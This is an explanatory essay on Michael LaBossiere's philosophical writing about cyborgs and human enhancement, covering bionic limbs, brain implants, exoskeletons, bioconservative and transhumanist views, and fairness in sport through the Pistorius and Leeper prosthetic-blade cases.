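# Michael LaBossiere on cyborgs, human enhancement and transhumanism

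## Who Michael LaBossiere is and what his cyborg essays ask

Michael LaBossiere is an American philosopher who teaches at Florida A&M University in Tallahassee and writes short essays for general readers on his website, A Philosopher's Blog. Some of the essays are about cyborgs, which here means humans with machine parts joined to their bodies. He discusses bionic limbs, powered suits and implanted weapons, and considers what might happen to people who replace so much flesh with machinery that they become more machine than human. The essays belong to a larger debate about human enhancement, in which philosophers and doctors also argue about drugs, surgery and genetic engineering.

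### Career and publishing habits

LaBossiere earned his doctorate at Ohio State University in 1993 and began teaching at Florida A&M University the same year. His faculty profile there, *Michael C. LaBossiere*, lists him as a professor since 2009 and includes courses in ethics, metaphysics and the theory of knowledge. His early journal articles were mostly on metaphysical topics such as substances and universals. He later wrote about artificial beings, including a chapter on how to test their moral status in the Oxford University Press collection *Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017). He is also a competitive runner, which helps explain why he uses a 5K race as an example of a fair contest.

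In graduate school, LaBossiere earned what he calls his ramen noodle money by writing for publishers of tabletop role-playing games, including R. Talsorian Games, which makes Cyberpunk. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Cyberpunk* entry, Michael Pondsmith designed the game, the first edition came out in 1988, and its rules stress dehumanisation among other themes. Characters can have implanted weapons and weapon-grade mechanical limbs, and they can develop cyberpsychosis, a fictional mental illness caused by replacing too much of the body with machinery. LaBossiere borrows both ideas, using the illness as a stand-in for whatever psychological side effects heavy augmentation might turn out to have.

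The blog covers far more than cyborgs. LaBossiere publishes a free edition on the newsletter service Substack and collects each year's posts in a cheap e-book. In *A Philosopher's Blog 2024 Available on Amazon*, LaBossiere (2024) promised short essays that readers could follow without a philosophy degree. LaBossiere (2026) announced the next volume on New Year's Day in *A Philosopher's Blog 2025*. That volume has hundreds of entries, with technology pieces on subjects from mind-uploading to exoskeletons, powered frames worn for strength or endurance. An older note from the bookseller LoveReading, *Books By Michael C. LaBossiere*, also mentions a regular magazine column, "Philosophical Provocations".

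He also rewrites old essays and posts them again. His site, *A Philosopher's View of the World*, lists "HitchBOT & Kant, Revisited", about a talking robot that two researchers sent to travel across the United States. An argument may therefore be years older than the date on the post.

### How he argues

Most of the cyborg essays rest on comparison. LaBossiere (2022), in *Argument Basics*, a text for students, gives the pattern in a form that anyone can check:

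- X and Y both have properties P, Q and R.
- X is morally acceptable (or morally wrong).
- So Y is morally acceptable (or morally wrong).

X is the familiar case and Y is the new one. The argument is inductive, so true premises make the conclusion likely but do not guarantee it. Its strength depends on how many properties the two cases share, whether those properties are relevant to the conclusion, and whether the cases differ in some relevant way. A critic can therefore dispute the premises or look for a relevant difference. LaBossiere's example is the argument that killing animals is wrong because killing humans is wrong and both can suffer. Descartes could reject this argument because he thought that humans have minds and animals do not.

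The difficulty with such comparisons is deciding which features are relevant. When LaBossiere compares rats with humans to predict the effect of a nerve poison, he knows from biology that having a nervous system matters and having a tail does not. No such science settles which features of a bionic leg matter morally. Two people who accept eyeglasses for different reasons will disagree about how far the comparison with eyeglasses applies.

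LaBossiere often begins by deciding who bears the burden of proof. If a prosthetic leg only restores some of what an injured person's lost leg did, he puts the burden on whoever calls it immoral, and the leg is acceptable if the critic has no good argument. This starting point favours new devices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, substantially revised November 2025) points out that the history of eugenics tends to shift the burden to advocates of enhancement. After the twentieth-century campaigns to "breed better people", many readers expect these advocates to show how their proposals differ. LaBossiere's presumption is easier to accept for a prosthetic leg that an adult chooses than for a change that parents make to a child.

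LaBossiere's treatment of drone swarms, a subject well away from cyborgs, shows his method. A swarm is a large group of cheap armed drones that attack together. He starts from the familiar case of a single drone and argues that the number of machines makes no moral difference, so assassinating someone with a swarm is right or wrong exactly when doing it with one drone is. He then considers the objection that swarms are so cheap that everyone could have one once somebody steals or sells the control software. In his example, $12,000 worth of drones takes down a $12 million fighter jet. He replies that every weapon eventually spreads, so the usual ethics of weapon development applies, with due emphasis on the risk of making killing cheaper.

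That reply is right about the principle, but it doesn't settle which weapons are permissible. Suppose the principle is that governments should weigh the danger that a weapon will spread. It applies to both fighter jets and swarms, but it could permit the jet and forbid the swarm, because very few people can afford a jet. LaBossiere often concludes that a device raises no new moral problem. Even if old principles cover the device, someone may still have to work out whether they permit it.

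He draws those principles from more than one ethical theory. In a post listed on *A Philosopher's View of the World*, he explains that he relies heavily on virtue theory, which starts from good character, for his personal conduct and uses a different ethics for large-scale matters. In the essays on technology, he may weigh harms and benefits in one paragraph and appeal to what a country owes its soldiers in the next. A reader who rejects one of the theories can often still accept the conclusion because of another. The drawback is that he has no fixed rule for cases where the theories disagree.

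### Four questions about a modified body

LaBossiere's essays raise four questions that people easily confuse. Is the modification permissible? Is it fair to use it against others? Is the modified being still human? And whether or not it is biologically human, is it a person, with the full moral standing normally given to adult humans?

An invented case shows how the answers can differ. Ines, a healthy woman of thirty, pays a competent surgeon to replace her eyes with cameras that see in near darkness. A year later she applies for a job as a night lookout. The examiners tell all candidates to rely on their natural sight, but Ines keeps quiet about the cameras and comes first. She likes being modified, and over the next forty years she replaces her limbs, her skin and most of her organs, until little living tissue remains besides her brain.

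The eye operation looks permissible, since it was safe, Ines chose it and it hurt nobody. Her conduct in the test was unfair, because she broke a condition that the other candidates kept to. Whether she is still human at seventy is debatable, since she had human parents and has a human brain, but little else of her is biological. It seems clear that she is a person, as long as she still thinks, remembers her life and keeps her promises. If the examiners had allowed any kind of eye, the test would have been fair. If the surgeon had lied to her about the risks, the operation would have been wrong, but she would still be just as much a person.

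Keeping the questions apart prevents some bad inferences. Even if Ines cheated, it doesn't follow that she should have kept her old eyes. Nor would it follow that anyone may own her, even if she no longer belonged to the species *Homo sapiens*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces many apparent disagreements about enhancement to the word "human", which can refer to a species or to membership of the moral community. The same ambiguity affects the abortion debate, where people who agree that a fetus is biologically human may still disagree about whether it is a person.

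LaBossiere uses "moral status" to mean that a being itself can be wronged, and not only its owner or others. On most views today, beating a dog wrongs the dog, whereas smashing a parked car wrongs the car's owner. A being can therefore have moral status in LaBossiere's sense without being a person. He applies the same terms to robots, which he thinks could in principle be persons. The philosopher Allen Buchanan, whose terms the encyclopedia entry adopts, calls this kind of status "moral standing" and uses "status" to compare how much beings' interests count. In Buchanan's terms, a chicken and a human both have standing, but the human has higher status.

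### Restoring and augmenting

The devices are of two kinds. Restorative bionics give back some or all of the function of a lost limb or organ, such as a mechanical lower leg for a soldier who lost hers to a bomb. Augmentative devices make a person better at something than an unaided human body allows. Brey (2014), in *Prosthetics*, describes a field that works mainly on restoring damaged functions, with a growing interest in augmenting normal ones.

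Both headings describe uses, so one machine can fall under either. An exoskeleton may let an injured man walk or let a healthy warehouse worker lift twice as much. Surgery can also serve either purpose. In the encyclopedia's example, an operation to strengthen a cyclist's ankle is treatment after an injury, but it raises concerns about enhancement when the cyclist only wants to win. LaBossiere's "augmentation" is also broader than "enhancement", which in the academic literature usually means a biomedical intervention that improves the body beyond what health requires. An exoskeleton that its wearer takes off after a shift doesn't change the body, so it fits that definition poorly, though it raises many of the same moral questions.

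The line between therapy and enhancement matters to doctors and insurers because it is supposed to mark where their obligations stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews three attempts to draw it. The first leaves the decision to the health professions, so that treatment is whatever their standards of care endorse. But doctors disagree about what medicine is for, and the professions have a long record of redefining new problems as medical ones. The second defines treatment as restoring patients to what people of similar age and gender can do, and counts anything beyond that as enhancement. But vaccines can raise resistance to disease above the normal range, and hardly anyone thinks doctors should stop giving them. Powered wheelchairs pose a similar problem, since they can go farther than a person can walk without tiring, and it would be strange to limit their range for that reason.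 The third ties treatment to a diagnosable disease, so growth hormone is treatment for a child with a diagnosed deficiency and enhancement for a child with normal levels. But people can easily coin new diseases, and cosmetic surgeons already justify their work as relief for psychological suffering. Even a sharp line would keep few enhancements off the market, because most arrive as therapies and doctors can then prescribe them for other purposes. The two uses of a drug or device are still different, though, and may deserve different moral treatment.

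LaBossiere measures a restorative device against the part it replaces, so he does not need to define disease. This works well for a wounded soldier but less well for a person born without a leg, who has no original to compare it with. Age also complicates the comparison. If a seventy-year-old runner gets an artificial knee as good as the natural one was at twenty, it is unclear whether the surgeon has restored the knee or augmented it. This matters less to LaBossiere than to an insurer, because he accepts both restoration and augmentation that does no serious harm. He therefore seldom needs to know exactly where one ends and the other begins to judge whether a device is permissible. He needs the distinction more when he discusses fairness in competition.

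Writers who would allow therapy but refuse some enhancements most need a distinction between the two. Bioconservatism is the view that some enhancements should be refused because they threaten human nature or dignity. Francis Fukuyama, for example, has argued that biomedical enhancement, especially genetic enhancement, threatens our humanity, and George Annas has called for a treaty to protect the human species. Transhumanists hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of human biology, and that doing so would often be a good idea. In *Contested Culture*, the transhumanist Vita-More (2013) answers the worry about tampering with human nature by arguing that humans have been changing since their earliest days, so further change is typical of the species. Almost nobody on either side objects to new tools for healing.

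Much of this debate has been about genes, and only part of it applies to machines. A bionic arm is not inherited, so fears about altering the human gene pool do not apply, though fears about dignity and equality might. LaBossiere is closer to the transhumanists on whether a healthy adult may replace a working arm with a mechanical one, since he accepts this as a lifestyle choice if the procedure is safe. This placement is inferred from his judgments about individual devices, as he does not start from a general doctrine about the human future.

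## Which changes to the body LaBossiere accepts

LaBossiere accepts nearly every change to the body that he discusses, as long as it is safe and the person wants it. He gives his main reasons in an essay on bionics dated 8 July 2026, which starts with artificial legs for wounded soldiers and ends with people who would like to replace a healthy arm with a mechanical one. Other essays cover exoskeletons and brain implants.

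### Who should pay for a bionic leg

LaBossiere does not object to devices that restore what an injury took away, so he moves quickly to whether anyone has a duty to provide them. He considers whether the state might owe bionic limbs to soldiers hurt on duty, and whether insurers might owe them to the general public. The usual objection is the price. A utilitarian, who judges a policy by its total benefits and harms, could make this argument by saying that the devices cost more than the good they do, so neither the state nor insurers should buy them.

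LaBossiere replies that the state owes a debt to injured soldiers. In his example, Sally lost her leg serving her country, and if the country can give her a bionic one, it should. That debt would stand even if the money could do more good elsewhere, just as someone who wrecks a neighbour's car has to replace it even if a charity could make better use of the money. It is less clear whether the country owes Sally the best leg on the market or only one that gets her to the shops. The argument also covers few people. A firefighter hurt at work could make a similar claim, but a child born without a leg could not, because she didn't lose it serving others. Her parents would need a different argument, perhaps that a decent society meets serious medical needs however they arise, and LaBossiere doesn't make that argument in the bionics essay.

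Private insurance is a harder case, because in the United States it is largely a business. On the contractual view, an insurer owes customers only what their policies promise, so it must pay for Sam's replacement leg if his policy covers one but owes Bill nothing if his policy doesn't. LaBossiere presents this as what a financially minded person could argue and does not say that he agrees. Even if the view is right about what the company owes, Bill is still missing a leg, and the government could require every policy to cover a replacement.

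LaBossiere then responds to the cost argument by saying that paying more for a good prosthetic may save money in the end. Poor prosthetics cause pain and damage muscle and bone, which leads to further bills, while a good one avoids many of these problems and helps the wearer return to work or active duty. He gives no figures, but an invented example shows that the saving depends partly on the patient's age. If a basic leg costs $10,000 and leads to $4,000 a year in treatment, and a bionic leg costs $60,000 and leads to $1,000 a year, the bionic leg costs $50,000 more and saves $3,000 a year. It therefore pays for itself in nearly 17 years, which makes it a good purchase for a patient of thirty but probably not for one of eighty.

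If the better leg also lets the wearer take a job at $40,000 a year, society recovers the difference in a little over a year. But the insurer doesn't receive those wages, and the customer may well change insurers long before the 17 years end. A government that treats its veterans for life and taxes their earnings is much better placed to collect the savings. The argument therefore gives the state a stronger reason to pay than it gives a private company. This is awkward for LaBossiere, because the argument from debt already applied to soldiers.

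### Augmentation and the comparison with tattoos

LaBossiere thinks augmentation is generally acceptable if it has no serious side effects, such as cyberpsychosis, and does no other harm. He also mentions augmented criminals, poor people who cannot compete with the augmented rich, and pressure to upgrade.

This condition is harder to apply than it looks, because many improvements also have drawbacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of faster reflexes, which might help a military pilot in combat but make an airline pilot more prone to error. A device could therefore meet LaBossiere's condition for one wearer but not for another with a different job.

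He treats the replacement of healthy parts as a lifestyle choice. He argues that because adults may get tattoos and piercings, they should also be free to "biodecorate", provided that the devices and operations are safe. In each case, a person alters her own body for her own reasons, which is an important similarity. But a tattooed arm still works as an arm, and if its owner comes to hate the tattoo, she can cover it or pay for laser treatment. She cannot get her old arm back if she comes to hate a bionic one.

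She will also need batteries, spare parts and perhaps software for the rest of her life, and only one company may make them. LaBossiere has a similar complaint about household goods. He is keeping a washing machine from 1997, partly because manufacturers can stop supporting "smart" appliances or charge a subscription for features that the buyer already has, such as heated car seats. He doesn't apply the complaint to artificial limbs, but the problem is much more serious there, since a dead washing machine is easier to replace. Blind people with retinal implants from the American company Second Sight faced it in 2020, when the company laid off most of its staff and they could no longer count on it for repairs.

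LaBossiere could answer that people already make permanent choices about their bodies, such as having a vasectomy that surgeons cannot reverse or having their nose reshaped simply because they dislike it. This is a good answer about permanence, but it compares enhancement to elective surgery instead of to a tattoo. Before elective surgery, most people expect a careful explanation of the risks and a surgeon who is willing to refuse. For cybernetic implants, they might reasonably also expect a guarantee of spare parts.

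Motive raises a further difficulty for the lifestyle argument. LaBossiere has in mind both people who want to augment themselves and people who replace a healthy part out of psychological "desire or need". The argument fits the first group much better than it fits someone who feels constant distress at having a working leg. Few people who get a tattoo need one, but this person may need treatment, and the surgeon would have to find out whether removing the leg would relieve the distress.

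### Implants in the brain

LaBossiere applies the same reasoning to deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that stimulate parts of the brain. The modern treatment dates from 1987, when Alim-Louis Benabid and colleagues published a paper on using it to suppress the tremors of Parkinson's disease. LaBossiere finds its medical use no more troubling than surgery on a broken bone. He spends more time on healthy people who might want an implant to feel a little happier. He compares using one for constant bliss to drinking oneself into a stupor, but thinks a modest lift would be more like having a drink with dinner. He adds that an implant might even count as preventive medicine if it kept depression away, as exercise can help prevent diabetes.

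LaBossiere defends improving memory and other mental abilities by comparing it to cosmetic surgery. He argues that if people may have surgery to improve their looks, they may have it to improve their minds, and he suggests that a better memory is a more admirable goal than a better face. The argument won't persuade anyone who already objects to cosmetic surgery. Even people who accept cosmetic surgery may think that opening a healthy skull is a different kind of risk, particularly while doctors know little about the long-term effects. The comparison to a drink with dinner is also generous, because a drink wears off by morning, whereas an implant can go on working for years and its owner may be tempted to turn it up. LaBossiere grants that people will abuse any technology they can abuse.

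LaBossiere rejects implants that take control of a person. He starts from an experiment in which Michel Maharbiz and Hirotaka Sato connected electronics to a beetle's muscles and nervous system and steered it like a remote-controlled plane. LaBossiere worries that engineers could move from beetles to birds, then to dogs and finally to humans, though he adds that they could stop before reaching humans. He says that controlling a human this way for spying or combat would be enslavement and clearly wrong. He objects to the loss of freedom, so his objection would apply even if the implant were perfectly safe.

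### Weapons and exoskeletons

LaBossiere, who knows implanted weapons from his work on Cyberpunk, does not think they raise a new moral problem. A gun inside a mechanical hand is still a gun, and people already have an ethics of weapons, including concealed ones. If it is wrong to shoot a shopkeeper with a pistol, it is equally wrong to do it with a gun built into a forearm.

Carrying the weapon is less simple. Suppose Dov, who has a gun built into his arm, has to testify in a court that forbids firearms. The guards can take everybody else's pistol at the door and return it later. Unless Dov's gun detaches, they must either let it in or keep him out, though the court needs his evidence. The implant creates a conflict that an ordinary pistol doesn't, between keeping guns out of court and letting witnesses testify. LaBossiere could rightly say that both principles are old, but somebody still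 has to decide what Dov should do.

His confidence comes partly from his view that any adequate ethical theory must extend to new cases. If an invention "broke" a theory, he holds, the theory had been inadequate all along. On that view, hardly anything could count as technology outpacing ethics.

LaBossiere has a similar view of exoskeletons. He compares a soldier's powered frame to a truck, which also helps soldiers move faster and carry more. He imagines that some soldiers would become overconfident, which he calls "Iron Man Syndrome", and that others would use their strength to bully civilians or prisoners. He thinks training and discipline can deal with both problems.

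LaBossiere compares exoskeletons used at work to forklifts. The roboticist Noel Sharkey worried that an exoskeleton would spare construction workers' muscles and let them keep working until they were mentally exhausted, so he suggested one that switches off after six hours. LaBossiere replies that forklift drivers, lawyers and teachers can tire in the same way, and that the remedy is to regulate working hours. He also thinks a simple timer would be unfair to employers because the next shift could not use the machine, though a timer that restarted for each new worker would solve that.

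The forklift is a good comparison for fatigue, but it leaves out some of what Erden and Rainey discuss in *An Ethical Assessment of Powered Exoskeletons* (2024), which covers the wearer's autonomy, the risk of coercion and the data a frame might record, as well as health. Because a frame moves with a worker's hips and knees, its data could show her employer that her back is getting worse before she has told anyone, which a forklift is unlikely to do. Employers' use of medical information is an old problem too, so LaBossiere can still claim that nothing here is new, but he would have to look beyond the forklift for guidance.

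LaBossiere's own strongest reservation about exoskeletons is that they could make life too easy. In an essay of 3 February 2025, he mentions researchers' talk of running through the woods at 20 miles an hour for hours without tiring. He thinks this sounds fun, though the trees would be a problem. But he worries that the frame would do the running for its wearer, as a motorcycle's engine does for its rider, whereas a bicycle only adds to the rider's own effort. He concludes that since there is nothing wrong with riding a motorcycle on a suitable trail, there is nothing wrong with running there in an exoskeleton.

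That settles the matter for recreation, but LaBossiere still worries about everyday use. A driver still has to walk across the car park, whereas someone could wear an exoskeleton into the shop and let it lift the groceries too. Healthy people might lose even the little exercise they now can't avoid. LaBossiere replies that mobility scooters already exist and most people who don't need one don't use one. This only partly reassures him, because cars have already affected people's fitness. He is right to hesitate, since a scooter is slow and awkward indoors and few healthy people would enjoy having one. A light frame that made its wearer fast and strong would be far more tempting. Still, the harm falls mainly on the person who chooses to use it, and LaBossiere doesn't call for a ban.

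### Human nature and posthuman dignity

LaBossiere's worry about ease concerns fitness. Leon Kass, a physician and philosopher who chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, has a deeper objection. He thinks people should respect their particular nature as humans. Turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and Kass suspects that turning him into something more than a man might do so too. He also thinks enhancement can make an achievement meaningless. People who learn by training and practice can understand how they are improving. But the subject of a biomedical enhancement "plays no role at all", Kass writes in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and feels effects that he cannot understand in human terms.

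This objection is stronger against a pill or a mood implant than against a bionic arm, which its owner has to learn to use. Frances Kamm replies that a person may choose an enhancement after careful thought, and then it is hard to see why the result should count as passive. Even if climbing a mountain unaided has a special value, it doesn't follow that it is better overall than climbing it with help. LaBossiere's contrast between the bicycle and the motorcycle partly resembles Kass's view, since both men care whether the person is still doing the work. But Kass worries about the worth of the achievement, while LaBossiere worries mostly about people's health.

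Francis Fukuyama makes a political case for bioconservatism in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He argues that humans have equal rights because they share some essential quality, which he calls Factor X. This is what remains after setting aside a person's colour, class, sex and talents. He thinks it lies in how capacities such as reason, language and emotion come together in a whole human being, rather than in any one of them. Altering one capacity could therefore damage others. As an example, he wrote in a 2004 article that people who never felt jealousy would never feel love either.

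By human nature, Fukuyama means the traits typical of the species that come from its genes. A metal leg changes neither its owner's genes nor her capacity for love, so his argument gives her little reason to refuse it. His argument is more relevant to LaBossiere's mood implant. If someone used electrodes to remove her jealousy and then no longer cared much about her husband, Fukuyama would have predicted it. But LaBossiere could also recognise this harm under his condition about serious side effects, without any theory of a human essence.

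Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped found the World Transhumanist Association, answers both men in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005). He replies to Kass that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, so being natural does not show that something should be kept. He then distinguishes dignity as the moral status that entitles someone to respect from dignity as a kind of nobility or excellence, which some people have more of than others. Bostrom sees no reason why posthumans, whose capacities would far exceed those of present humans, should lack either. He also argues that respecting them would not require anyone to respect ordinary humans less. Western societies once denied full moral status to slaves and women, and extending it to them did not take it away from the men who already had it.

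Bostrom also points out that people today live very differently from their hunter-gatherer ancestors. They read, live in cities and survive diseases that used to be fatal, and few would say that they have lost their dignity as a result. This argument works against the idea that any large change to human life is degrading, but it is weaker against Fukuyama, who can reply that people's emotions stayed much the same through these changes, and that altering the emotions themselves is different.

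LaBossiere is also wary of appeals to nature. In response to the complaint that cyborg beetles are unnatural, he says the critic would first need an account of "natural" that makes such changes wrong, and he doesn't try to supply one. But in his essays on bionics, exoskeletons and brain implants, he doesn't call himself a transhumanist or share Bostrom's enthusiasm for a posthuman future. Bostrom thinks some posthuman lives could be far better than any that people can live now, and he wants people to have the chance to live them. LaBossiere would let a healthy adult have a mechanical arm for much the same reason he would let her have a tattoo, and he doesn't urge anyone to get either.

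## When enhancement is unfair

LaBossiere would let a healthy adult replace her legs with better ones, but not run an ordinary race on them. In the bionics essay, he asks whether a device used in sport gives the athlete an advantage over organic parts and whether she still moves under her own power.

### Advantage and self-propulsion

LaBossiere explains the advantage test with a 5K foot race. Entering on a motorcycle would be unfair, and he thinks it would be just as unfair to enter on bionic legs that are faster or more tireless than organic ones. He says the same of a pitcher with a bionic arm and eye. A device passes the test if it only lets someone compete as he would have with his original parts. If the device is worse than the original, its wearer is at a disadvantage, and LaBossiere suggests special categories of competition, some of which already exist.

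The self-propulsion test rests on a comparison with a mobility scooter. Someone who rode one in a 5K might come last, but she wouldn't have run the race. LaBossiere thinks organisers could bar powered legs for the same reason, even if the legs allowed only a slow jog. He makes an exception for events where the point is to take part, such as charity walks.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose Marta used to run 5K in 25 minutes, before an accident in which she lost both legs below the knee. On powered legs she finishes in 40 minutes. She passes the advantage test because she is slower than before, but fails the self-propulsion test because motors supplied much of the energy. The next year she runs on unpowered carbon springs that are longer than her old shins, and finishes in 22 minutes. She passes the self-propulsion test because all the energy comes from her own muscles, but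 she probably fails the advantage test, unless better training explains the three-minute improvement over her old time.

The example shows that the advantage test needs a baseline. LaBossiere compares the device with the athlete's original parts, rather than comparing the athlete with her rivals, because every good runner has an advantage over slower ones. A man who takes 45 minutes might well feel cheated when Marta still beats him with 40 on powered legs, but his time is not the baseline. This choice is sensible, though someone has to know how fast she would have been without the device.

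### Hidden motors and separate races

LaBossiere expects that athletes will one day be able to hide an exoskeleton under their clothes, which is impossible with today's models. In his essay of February 2025, he says that racing with one would be cheating in the same way as blood doping or cutting the course. He compares it to the case of a cyclist accused of racing with a motor hidden in the bicycle's frame, and sees no moral difference between a motor that drives the bicycle and an exoskeleton that helps the athlete's body.

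LaBossiere is right that hidden devices are unfair, because the athlete is breaking a rule that everyone else follows. The harder cases involve athletes who wear a device openly and ask permission. They aren't cheating, but officials still have to decide what the rule should be.

LaBossiere has no objection to separate competitions for augmented athletes, which he thinks might be very popular. A race between people in exoskeletons would be no more morally problematic than a motorcycle race. Adding exoskeletons to cross-country running would create a new sport, much as replacing pedal bicycles with electric ones would. But he worries that American football in exoskeletons could be lethal. He expects each sport to settle the matter by applying its existing standards for tolerable injuries, probably after some terrible accidents.

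### Oscar Pistorius and the running blade

LaBossiere sees little reason to worry about simple running blades, since they seem inferior to legs. His example is Oscar Pistorius, a South African sprinter who lost both lower legs as a small child and ran on curved carbon-fibre blades. The blades had no motor, so they pass the self-propulsion test easily, but it is much less clear whether they gave him an advantage.

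The International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF) asked a biomechanist in Cologne to test Pistorius. According to McArdle (2008), the IAAF concluded that the blade had a mechanical advantage of more than 30% over a healthy ankle. It banned Pistorius in January 2008, and he appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which lifted the ban in May. Richard, Issanchou and Ferez (2020), in *Fairness, Regulation of Technology and Enhanced Human*, stress that the arbitrators found only that the IAAF had not proved an "overall net advantage", and allowed it to return with better evidence. The arbitrators were right to ask for an overall comparison, because a blade could outperform an ankle in one respect and still slow its wearer at the start.

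In *The fastest runner on artificial legs*, Weyand, Bundle and colleagues (2009) reported treadmill tests of Pistorius from early 2008. He used 17% less oxygen per kilometre than 400-metre runners with similar best times, but only 3.8% less than elite distance runners. In all-out runs, he tired almost exactly as a formula for ordinary sprinters predicted. His stride was very different from other sprinters'. At sprinting speeds, each foot stayed on the ground about 15% longer, he swung each leg forward in about 15% less time, and he pushed on the ground with about 19% less force. The team called running on blades "physiologically similar but mechanically different" from running on legs.

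The team then split over what the difference meant. Weyand and Bundle argued that it made Pistorius much faster, in a published debate with Kram, Grabowski and colleagues (2010). They used this formula:

speed = steps per second × contact length × average push

Contact length is the distance the body travels while one foot is on the ground, and push is measured as a multiple of body weight. At top speed, Pistorius took about 5.1 steps a second, with a contact length of about 1.16 metres and a push of 1.84. Multiplying these gives roughly the 10.8 metres a second he reached. Weyand and Bundle replaced his leg-swing time of 0.284 seconds with the 0.359 seconds typical of track athletes, and shortened his contact length to 1.05 metres. With these changes, he would take 4.3 steps a second and reach 8.3 metres a second. They estimated that this would add nearly 12 seconds to his 400-metre time.

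Kram and colleagues called this absurd, and asked whether Michael Johnson, the world record holder, would have finished in 31 seconds with both legs amputated. They pointed out that Pistorius was the only double amputee anyone had measured at sprinting speed. They also suggested that he might swing his legs quickly to make up for blades that stopped him from pushing hard.

The 12-second figure depends on assuming that Pistorius would have pushed just as weakly with natural legs. If he had pushed as hard as the track athletes, at 2.30 times body weight, the same formula gives a speed of about 10.4 metres a second, and most of the advantage disappears. Weyand and Bundle replied that a runner whose feet stay on the ground longer needs less force, so a weak push was not a sign of a handicap. They added that his leg swing was more than three standard deviations quicker than the average for world-class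 100-metre sprinters. That is good evidence that the blades changed how he ran, but it doesn't establish how fast he would have been with natural legs.

### Blake Leeper's height

The case of Blake Leeper, an American sprinter also missing both legs below the knee, produced a clearer answer. In 2018 he ran 400 metres in 44.42 seconds, faster than the qualifying time for the next Olympics. By then the IAAF required athletes like him to prove that their blades gave them no overall advantage. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2020/A/6807 Blake Leeper v. International Association of Athletics Federations* (2020) struck down that requirement. The three arbitrators thought it unfair to make disabled athletes pay for complex research to prove a negative, when the IAAF had to show that other new technology gave an unfair advantage. The ruling put the burden of proof on the objector, as LaBossiere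 does for restorative devices.

Leeper still lost. The arbitrators asked whether he ran 400 metres faster on his blades than he would have with biological legs, which is close to LaBossiere's own test. Everyone agreed that the blades slowed his start, by between half a second and 1.41 seconds. Alena Grabowski, who had tested him for his application, added 0.4 seconds for the bends and concluded that the blades cost him 1.81 seconds. If so, Leeper would have run 42.57 seconds with biological legs, almost half a second faster than the world record. By the same reasoning, he would also have held the 100-metre record. The arbitrators thought it more likely that the blades were helping him in some way.

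The arbitrators decided that the advantage came from the length of the blades. Leeper stood 189.2 centimetres tall on them. Under the para athletics formula, which estimates an amputee's greatest natural height from the rest of the body, his limit was 174.4 centimetres. A longer leg carries the body farther while the foot is on the ground, which increases the contact length in the formula for speed. Weyand and Bundle, now advising the IAAF, estimated that shortening the blades by 15 centimetres would add about eight seconds to his time. The arbitrators accepted that he gained "several seconds".

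That estimate came from the same two scientists as the disputed 12 seconds, but the arbitrators also had evidence from race results. In 2010 Kram and colleagues wrote that only one amputee had ever broken 50 seconds. The Court of Arbitration for Sport counted 29 male double amputees who had done so since 2012, a large number for so small a group. Runners with one amputated leg showed no similar cluster of fast times. This fits the height explanation, because a runner with one natural leg can't use a much longer prosthesis on the other side.

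Leeper applied again with blades that made him 185.42 centimetres tall, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2021) dismissed that appeal as well. He objected that the height formula came from a study of white athletes and that nobody had properly checked it on Black athletes like him. The arbitrators found no evidence that it was wrong for him, but they urged the governing body, by then called World Athletics, to check it on Black athletes. That request is reasonable because the formula is used to decide who may race.

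The scientists went on arguing. Beck, Taboga and Grabowski (2022), in *Sprinting with prosthetic versus biological legs*, reported that no double amputee had beaten non-amputees on any measure of 400-metre performance. They calculated that the best acceleration over the first 20 metres by an athlete on blades was 40% slower. Researchers who had tested both Pistorius and Leeper replied in *Artificially long legs directly enhance long sprint running performance* (2022) that Leeper had run more slowly on shorter blades. Connick, Beckman and Tweedy (2023), in *Sprinting with bilateral transtibial running-specific prostheses versus biological limbs*, objected that the original paper was a case study without an experimental control.

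The comparison that Beck and colleagues made also has a simpler problem, which is that an athlete can gain from a device without being the best in the world at anything. If a drug turned a mediocre sprinter into a good one, it would have helped him even if other sprinters still started faster, took bends faster and had more stamina. To apply LaBossiere's test, officials have to compare how Leeper runs on blades with how he would run on biological legs, and the times on shorter blades are closer to that comparison.

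These cases therefore count less against LaBossiere's principle than against his remark about blades. An unpowered blade can give an unfair advantage if it is long enough. He could accept this and keep the test unchanged, but he would have to give up the idea that simple devices can usually be allowed without close scrutiny.

### The Cybathlon

The organisers of some competitions want devices to give an advantage. The university ETH Zurich held the first Cybathlon, for people with amputations or paralysis, in October 2016, and 66 teams took part, according to NUVO's *The World's First Cybathlon*. They competed with powered legs, arms, wheelchairs, exoskeletons and other devices, often at everyday tasks such as climbing stairs or handling laundry pegs. The organisers wrote the rules to give competitors with newer technology an advantage over those with older devices.

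The event still needed fairness rules. Richard and colleagues explain that organisers checked each competitor's impairment to limit the differences between competitors, and did not let anyone else steer a device by remote control. The organisers called competitors "pilots", and much of the contest depended on how well they controlled their machines. This supports LaBossiere's view that augmented sport can have fair rules of its own, though most of the equipment would have failed his self-propulsion test.

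One of the races shows how hard that test can be to apply. Paralysed riders pedalled bicycles with their own leg muscles, but a machine sent the electrical signals that made those muscles contract. "Under her own power" seems to describe such a rider correctly, but it leaves out the machine's signals, which are the most interesting thing about her performance. For some devices, who decides what the body does matters more than who supplies the power.

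### Sandel's bionic batter

In *The Case Against Perfection* (2007), the political philosopher Michael Sandel discusses an argument about control. He imagines a baseball player with implanted computer chips that perfect the angle and timing of his swing, so that he hits every pitch in the strike zone for a home run. *Walking into the cyborg gym* (López Frías, 2018) quotes Sandel's conclusion that such an athlete's achievements would be "those of his inventor". On this view, enhancement erodes human agency. Sandel takes the argument seriously, but he thinks the deeper danger is the desire to master human nature instead of accepting talents as gifts.

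LaBossiere's advantage test clearly excludes this batter from ordinary baseball. The self-propulsion test is less helpful, because the batter may swing with his own muscles while the chips control when and where. Neither test applies to a league in which every player has the same chips. LaBossiere would presumably allow that league, since nobody in it has an unfair advantage. Sandel's inventor would still deserve most of the credit, and spectators might see little point in watching.

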